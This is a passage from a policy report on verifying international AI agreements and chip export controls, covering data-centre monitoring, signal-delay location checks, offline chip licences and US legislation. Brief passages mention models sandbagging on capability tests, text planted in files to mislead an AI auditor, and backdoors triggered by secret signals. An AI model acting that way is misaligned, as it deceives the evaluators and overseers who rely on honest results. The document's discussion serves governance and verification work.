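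To avoid depending on any single system, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features on AI chips, network taps, and sensors that check, for instance, whether declared jobs account for a data centre's power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss the same violation less than 2% of the time. But the failures would probably be related, since a state that can intimidate its engineers may also be able to tamper with the sensors they maintain. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

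A cruder method does not require checking the content of the jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips, say 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connection can carry text to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment, but not the code. This could enforce a ban on large training runs at sites that only serve users, but it would not reveal what those users were doing.

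### What a trained model can do

A verifier who knows which model a data centre is running may still want to know whether that model could help someone build a weapon. This check runs a set of tests on the model and produces a score, with proof of which model was tested.

Proving identity is the easier half. The verifier compares a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model in use. To keep both the model and the test questions secret, the parties could run the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these environments still need research and development before governments could rely on them in AI chips. Cankaya's auditing environment or a neutral data centre could also keep the model and questions secret without them, but would first have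 to be built.

Interpreting the score is harder. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been prompted poorly, or may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends that states keep some of their tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them. The prover then needs assurance that the secret tests measure what the verifier claims and are not designed to extract information. The report suggests evaluating the evaluations themselves, while accepting that this can never be perfect.

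Cankaya separates two kinds of decision that a treaty might require. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether to put it there, or whether its outputs served a forbidden purpose, takes judgement. AI systems might do some of this work inside the sealed environment. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of Anthropic's Claude classified chips as training or running a model, based on measurements such as power use and memory. In another protocol, an AI auditor reads private files but may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak. Text planted in the files could mislead such an auditor. Cankaya also lists backdoors among the unsolved problems. These are harmful behaviours that a developer has trained into a model and that appear only in response to a secret signal.

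### Whether anything is hidden

Taps, audits and tests apply to hardware the verifier already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the whole task into three sub-problems: preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring that all new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. They argue that finding those existing chips becomes intractable first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

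In the first two cases, the verifier starts with a known chip. Lowering the threshold increases the number of chips to watch and the total cost, but it doesn't make any individual chip harder to watch. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a site. When searching for hidden capacity, the verifier has no known chip to start from, and a smaller facility leaves fewer traces because it employs fewer people, uses less electricity and has less conspicuous cooling.

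Satellite detection of data centres is reliable above roughly 10 megawatts (MW), enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A 10 MW facility needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of 2,000 square metres. At a tenth of that size, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel. There are also many more small facilities to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

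The 10 MW figure is based on a single study of facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, though a determined state could make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI says many sites under 100 MW are missing from its map and could together hold a significant amount of compute.

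Production figures give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s running for 100 days at 40% efficiency would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any limit in the proposals they compare. Those chips would draw about 1,000 MW and be hard to miss in one place, but if they were spread across a hundred sites, each site would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

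If tracking new chips works, the verifier has to deal with hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can no longer grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore relies more on tracking chips than on searching for the buildings that house them. But even a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

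### How better algorithms erode a compute threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore becomes a less accurate indicator of danger over time.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability takes exactly that much compute today, and that the amount needed falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. The table shows what a violator would need for a 100-day run on H100s at 40% efficiency, assuming 1 MW per 1,000 chips.

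| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 289,000 | 289 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 96 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 11 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |

If the limit stays at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors can still enforce it, but it protects less each year. By year four, a legal run can achieve what would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. If negotiators lower the limit to keep pace, it still corresponds to the same level of danger, but soon after year three the chips needed to violate it fit in a building that satellites may miss. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, that point would come after nearly five years; if it fell tenfold each year, after about a year and a half. A violator willing to train for 300 days instead of 100 would need a third of the chips and reach that point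 a year sooner. Newer chips that do more work per watt would bring it even sooner.

The strictest proposal in the comparison bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 H100s could complete in 100 days. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing that limit. Enforcement would depend on chip registers, inspections and informants, so the proposal starts monitoring at 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten mention restricting research as a possible way to slow the decline in the compute needed, but do not assess whether it would work.

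### How ready each check is

At the end of 2026, governments could carry out some checks if they granted access. Others need research or equipment that nobody has yet proved against a determined state. For two claims, no known method would give a verifier real confidence.

| Claim | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips all enter the register | Factory, packaging and sales records | A register from factory to data centre | Checkable now, with the suppliers' cooperation |
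| Declared chips are where the owner says | Declarations, inspections, cameras | A count for each site | Checkable now, with physical access |
| No large facility is hidden | Satellite images, power and sales records, informants | A list of suspect sites | Mostly checkable now above 10 MW, less so under active concealment |
| Known chips ran only declared jobs | Hashes, manifests, sampled data | A pass or fail for each sample | Needs research: recomputation works in tests, but the complete system is unbuilt |
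| The tested model is the one in use | Hashes of both models | A match or mismatch | Needs research on secure places to run the test |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | The model and a set of tests | A score | No known method of proof |
| No small facility is hidden | The same sources as for large ones | Scattered leads | No known reliable method |

For the checks in the middle group, Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. They expect that a state could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until this work makes substantial progress.

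## Selling AI chips on verifiable conditions

Checks on where chips are would already be useful for export control. Without them, a government that licenses chip exports can either approve a sale and trust the buyer about where the chips will go, or refuse it and risk turning away an honest buyer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, says that generous approvals let smugglers divert chips on a large scale, while broad refusals send buyers to Chinese suppliers. Verification adds a third option, which is to approve the sale on the condition that the seller or the government can keep confirming where the chips are, who controls them or what they are doing.

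### How sellers lose sight of chips

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside.

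Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips have been smuggled into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025. If they were all H100s in one place, they could deliver about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% efficiency. An earlier estimate for a single year was 100,000, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives its range as tens of thousands to a million. Researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have found, so the totals depend heavily on a guess about how many schemes remain hidden.

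A chip often passes from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that American law does not hold Nvidia or the server maker responsible for a later resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips. Sellers must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid the answers. But a seller with no location data can often truthfully say that it did not know of any plan to divert the chips.

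*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Paperwork and visits can both fail to stop such traffic. In a case American prosecutors brought in 2026, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

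### Location verification by signal delay

The time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. Brass and Aarne set out a design based on this fact in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024); IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
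2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is random.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time t.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance d between chip and landmark satisfies d ≤ c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

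A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is. A fast reply is evidence of compliance, while a slow one may mean only that the network is poor.

The closer a landmark is to China, the faster a chip must reply to show that it is not there. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign.

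Signals in real networks travel much more slowly than light in a vacuum, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond and traffic takes detours and waits in queues. *AI compute governance* gives an example in which a round trip between a landmark and a chip 100 km away takes 6 milliseconds. Calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, that time shows only that the chip is within 900 km. Landmarks must therefore be near the data centres, ideally with good connections to them.

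*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier can locate a chip more precisely by using several landmarks and past data on typical delays. But these estimates lack the certainty of the physical limit. In the 6-millisecond case, a verifier who assumed ordinary internet routing would put the chip about 100 km away, even though a smuggler with a straight private fibre could respond in the same time from 600 km. The physical limit is therefore safer for enforcing a ban on chips entering a particular country.

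A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment. Someone with physical access might extract the key, leave a device that uses it in Malaysia and run the chip in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends better physical protection for the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by small physical differences instead of by a key. This method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements.

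A chip that is switched off cannot respond to the check, so the rules have to specify how to treat a failure to respond. If it is acceptable, a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet, but if it counts as a violation, every chip in storage or under repair triggers an alarm. Because a failure to respond is weak evidence by itself, the sensible rule is probably to require an inspection after a fixed period without a response. The check also does not work while chips are in transit. American authorities have covered part of that gap by hiding tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reuters, as quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

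Cost is not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software development would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure corresponds to 500 servers at $25,000 each, an estimate that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. Spread over a million exported chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year.

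Engineers have shown a rudimentary version of signal-delay checks working on H100s. The best evidence so far on performance at scale comes from simulations by Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Tavenner, they ran more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. Only those two methods met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. These results support using delay checks first and inspectors for follow-up. No one has yet tested the system at scale against a well-funded smuggler, so we don't know how often one would defeat it.

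### Checking custody, ownership and use

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a simple backup for the location check. A regulator would pick serial numbers at random and order the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Under the sampling formula for auditing records, if a buyer had diverted 5% of its chips, 60 random requests would give a 95% chance of requesting at least one diverted chip. Staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the regulator would first need a register of chips and owners, which does not exist.

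Ownership is harder to establish than location because it can change without any chip moving. Sellers can search company filings for links to restricted firms before a sale, but the results become outdated as soon as the buyer's shareholders change. Checks on use are even weaker. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to documentation checks and to comparing the buyer's declared use with its known line of business. They give a high rating to inspections, random returns and signal delay.

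Verifying a chip's location but not its use leaves a large gap. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary tied to China. The delay reading used to check its location would be the same in both cases. Senator Tim Scott raised the same problem at Huang's hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

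### From the Diffusion Rule to individual deals

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was the most ambitious attempt to set conditions on chip sales worldwide. It left 18 close allies largely unrestricted, kept the existing near-ban on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set quotas for most other countries. The quotas limited "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800.

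| Buyer outside the allied group | Limit on total processing performance | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| An approved company, per country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Companies based in the United States or an allied country could apply for a broader approval that didn't fix the number of chips. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Approved companies had to meet security standards and report to the government. A country's buyers could get more than six times the ordinary national quota through a single company that accepted oversight.

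The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration called the requirements burdensome and said they had damaged relations with countries downgraded to a second tier.

An older, narrower programme is still in effect. Since October 2024, the Commerce Department has been able to approve individual foreign data centres, which can then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Their operators must keep inventory logs, report every six months and allow American officials to visit. The department can withdraw its approval if a centre breaks the terms. This is probably the clearest example of conditional access to chips, though it relies mainly on records and visits.

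The Trump administration turned to individual deals for chip sales to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. The public announcement did not explain how officials would check compliance, so outsiders cannot easily judge how effective the conditions are.

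### The terms for China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for China case by case for chips scoring below 21,000 on total processing performance and with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, while its newer Blackwell chips are too powerful. An exporter must show that:

- American customers have enough supply;
- shipments to China will not exceed half of the volume of the same product sold in the United States;
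- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chip's performance;
- the buyer screens its own customers and will not put the chips to military use.

The United States also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the country for testing. Officials can check most of these terms before the chips leave. The most important condition is the ban on military use, which no outside inspector can reliably check once the chips are legally in China. Proof of the chips' location is of little help in checking how they are used.

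The penalties for cheating can be severe on paper. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government can also bar the offender from exporting. If a reseller kept a profit equal to half the value of a diverted shipment, the chance of being fined twice that value would have to be 25% to cancel the expected gain. The chance would have to be higher for shell companies abroad, which can disappear before paying. Prison is a stronger threat, but only where prosecutors can reach the people responsible.

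Beijing also decides whether sales go ahead. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports into mainland China. That is more than the estimated number of chips smuggled in two years.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future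 of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

Remote access is exempt because a company that serves a model from its own machines can cut off a foreign customer, which it can't do after handing over a copy of the model.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a condition of export. The version in an August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a covered chip could leave the country, and gave the Commerce Department a year to impose this. It also required licence holders to notify the government of problems, a duty that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes as covering credible evidence of diversion, tampering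 or unauthorised use. Under both requirements, a seller would receive location data and could no longer claim not to know what it showed.

A House committee advanced a looser version in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). This version requires, to the maximum extent practicable, "reliable verification" of whether chips have been diverted. The Commerce Department could accept periodic audits in place of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who can predict an audit has time to move the evidence. The staged inspection in the Super Micro case suggests this worry is justified. The department could address it by requiring surprise visits.

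On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. Other measures would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The House could vote within days, but on 8 December none of this was law. A separate bill to reward people who report smuggling was not law either, though the Senate had passed it unanimously in May (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*,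 2026).

Nvidia has acted before the legislation. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines server data with signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, although many of the others are in the United States or come from other makers. Providers in Southeast Asia that don't join the programme cannot become official Nvidia partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

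This makes Nvidia responsible for verifying its own customers, whose business it would lose by reporting them. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent auditors accredited by the government, but no accreditation system exists yet. Huang conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company can stop smuggling alone.

### Objections to tracked sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's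 decision to use signal delay on 100,000 chips is better evidence that the basic method is feasible, but it does not show that the method is secure.

Some critics say that tracking comes too late because hundreds of thousands of chips are already in China. New conditions of sale can't recover those chips, but they can limit future shipments, and older chips lose value as faster ones replace them. A software update could bring some chips already abroad into the system, but smugglers have a strong incentive not to install it, so tracking helps mainly with future sales.

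Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the added functions could weaken systems in allied countries too. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Supporters reply that the location check need reveal very little. In one design, the chip delays its reply so that the measurement confirms it is in the permitted region but shows little else about where it is.

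The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one. Buyers who worry about chips that stop working without permission would have reason to want a prohibition, along with the right to inspect the software.

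The commercial objection is that conditions reduce American companies' sales and push customers towards domestic substitutes. Huang argued in his testimony that it is in the national interest for the world to build its AI on American technology. The evidence that sales to China slow substitution there is weak. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that H200 sales ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power in the short term but do not appear to alter China's drive to make its own chips. The stockpile in Hong Kong supports this finding, since Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had already agreed to sell.

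The argument is stronger for countries with no chip industry of their own, where buyers might choose a Chinese supplier to avoid monitoring. Supporters of tracking instead expect it to let the US government approve more exports to those countries. Neither side has shown how buyers would respond. Comparing orders from monitored and unmonitored customers after Nvidia's new requirement takes effect would provide some evidence.

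### Whose race conditional sales ease

Current conditional sales mainly preserve the American lead. Huang was open about this aim, testifying that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. Scott began the hearing by saying that losing the race with China was not an option. In terms of the race models, location checks limit a rival's capability but don't give either side evidence about how carefully the other develops AI.

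A secure lead could still reduce some of the pressure. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, so a leader confident that its chips were not leaking might take more time over safety. But the same controls give the competitor that is behind a reason to hurry. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026), and it has continued to promote Chinese chips. If those efforts succeed, the United States will have less to withhold and be less able to see what China has.

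Conditional sales could do more for countries outside the US-China contest. If data centre operators in Malaysia or the Gulf can prove where their chips are, Washington has less reason to refuse them, and they would gain access without adding to China's computing power. Avellar and Grunewald also see export enforcement as a place to test methods that a later international agreement could use. That may be the larger benefit, because smugglers will attack the system in ways a laboratory trial would miss.

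A chip sale could ease the race between the two leading powers only if it depended on the buyer's conduct, such as limiting large training runs, and the seller accepted a matching limit. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, though they would threaten to restrict supply to get it to agree. The January 2026 licence terms put no such limit on American developers and allow China only chips that are already a generation behind.

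## Licences and limits built into chips

A seller who catches a buyer breaking the terms of a sale can refuse the next shipment, but the chips already delivered keep working. Offline licences would make it possible to restrict those chips too. An offline licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip built to require one slows down or stops unless its owner obtains another. Intel already sells something similar through Intel On Demand, where customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on its chips. Enforcing a rule against an owner who wants to break it is much harder, and most of the licensing designs for AI chips exist only on paper.

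### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The chip then goes through four steps:

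1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If all three checks succeed, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

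The second step prevents an owner from copying one licence to many chips or using it twice. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The chip never needs a network connection, because the owner can email the identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

A chip's licence has to expire because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a "stop" signal from the regulator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore calls expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch. The regulator disables a chip by not renewing its licence, so a smuggler who hides the chip in a shielded building can use it only until the licence expires.

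Designers can choose what happens when a licence expires. Petrie's chip stops computing entirely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a softer version, proposed by Kulp and colleagues in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, in which the chip's performance falls to 1% of its normal level. At that speed, a training run that should take 289 days would take 79 years.

### How much computation fits inside one licence

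Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieve 40% of that in practice. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 289 days. With 30-day licences, the company would need ten in a row to finish, and the regulator would have nine chances to refuse a renewal.

More generally, if N chips each perform r FLOP a second and the regulator wants them to perform no more than B FLOP in total between checks, a licence can last at most B/(N × r) seconds. The table applies this formula to larger clusters of the same chips.

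| Chips | FLOP in 30 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Longest licence that allows no more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 289 | 29 days |
| 30,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 96 | 9.6 days |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | 7 hours |

A 30-day licence would therefore constrain a run on 10,000 chips but barely affect one on 100,000, which could finish before the first renewal. The figures also assume 40% efficiency. A meter that counts clock cycles does not measure how much useful arithmetic the chip does in each cycle, so the licence can guarantee only the limit calculated for chips at full speed, which is 2.5 times as high.

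Owners could also save up licences. A company with six months' supply could keep using its chips for six months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more.

If licences last only seven hours, a connection that breaks in the morning could idle a million chips by the evening. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends licences that last days, so that owners have time to restore communications or bring in new licences on storage devices. For the largest clusters, licences that long would rule out a tight cap.

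Existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds of permanent records of used licences. A chip with room for 100 would run out of room in just over three months with daily licences, or in eight years with 30-day licences. The chip could avoid keeping records by generating a fresh random number for each request and accepting only a licence that contains it.

### Who signs, and on what evidence

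Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, since refusing customers brings them bad publicity. They could still deliver licences that a regulator has approved.

A valid licence shows only that the owner stayed within its allowance. To verify compliance with other rules, the regulator has to tie renewal to other evidence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the chips were used as promised. Any of the checks on location or computation could supply this evidence. If a surprise inspection finds 500 chips missing, for example, the regulator can stop licensing them, and they will stop working within one licence period wherever they are.

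Requiring chip owners to renew a licence reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary condition of sale, the government must discover a violation and then act on it, whereas an owner who needs a renewal must keep demonstrating compliance. Errors therefore do more harm, since a lost file or a faulty sensor could idle a data centre that had broken no rule. A workable scheme would need a short extension for disputed cases, but the extension would also give a cheating owner time to complete more computation.

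Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. If n parties hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, k parties must collude to license something forbidden, and n − k + 1 can block a licence by refusing to sign. With nine parties and a two-thirds rule, six must sign to issue a licence, and any four can block it.

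If two rival states issue licences and either signature is enough, each can license its own chips and the scheme restrains neither. If both signatures are required, each state can shut down the other's licensed chips by refusing to sign. Suppose the United States and China adopted 30-day licences that needed both signatures. A state that caught the other cheating could stop the other's licensed chips within 30 days without sanctions or force, which would sharply reduce what the other could gain by cheating with those chips. But it could do the same in a dispute over tariffs. The threat of retaliation in kind would probably discourage this, but only weakly if one economy depends on its licensed chips much more than the other does.

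In Gan's model, the threat that the other side will restart its chips deters a state from secretly breaking out. A two-signature rule could also undermine this threat, because the betrayed state could not restart its licensed chips without the cheat's consent. A state with hidden, unlicensed chips could then race alone while its rival was locked out of its own data centres. Negotiators could let the second-signature requirement lapse after a notice period, but the period would have to be short enough for the betrayed state to catch up, and a cheat could also use this provision to restart its own licensed chips.

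*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative, its lowest category. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what would happen if one failed to respond.

### Metering operations and limiting connections

Clock cycles are easy to count, but the count does not distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists more informative quantities to meter, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory, traffic between chips and energy use. Nvidia's H100 already counts several of these, but its counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore describes them as the weakest basis for metering when a chip's owner is determined to evade it. It presents them as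 a stopgap for domestic rules, where data centre operators are likely to cooperate.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget in FLOP. An outside authority would decide whether to renew the budgets based on current risks, and could slow all licensed development at once by declining. But a budget for each chip does not limit the size of a training run, because 10,000 chips with only 10²¹ FLOP each have a combined budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that caps training runs also has to cover how chips work together.

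One approach is to limit communication between chips. Inspectors could enforce the limit through cables and network equipment, as in the earlier example of groups of 128 chips, or the chips could enforce it themselves. In the "fixed set" design by Kulp and colleagues, a chip exchanges data at full speed only with approved partners. The US Commerce Department has sought comments on a similar idea, which would limit communication outside the approved group to 1 gigabyte a second.

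This could work because a group of 128 chips at the speeds assumed above would need about 62 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP alone, and slow links make it hard for groups to share the job. Groups that share it must exchange updates to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2,000 gigabytes, which takes 33 minutes over a link of 1 gigabyte per second. Ordinary training makes an exchange after every step, and a step takes seconds.

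However, developers are learning to train with far fewer exchanges. If groups exchanged updates once every ten hours, the 33-minute wait would waste only about 5% of their time, provided the model still learned well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It found no published analysis of what speed limit would block frontier training while leaving other scientific computing alone. Communication limits may gain some years, but an agreement based on them alone would probably weaken quickly.

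### FlexHEG: rules that can change

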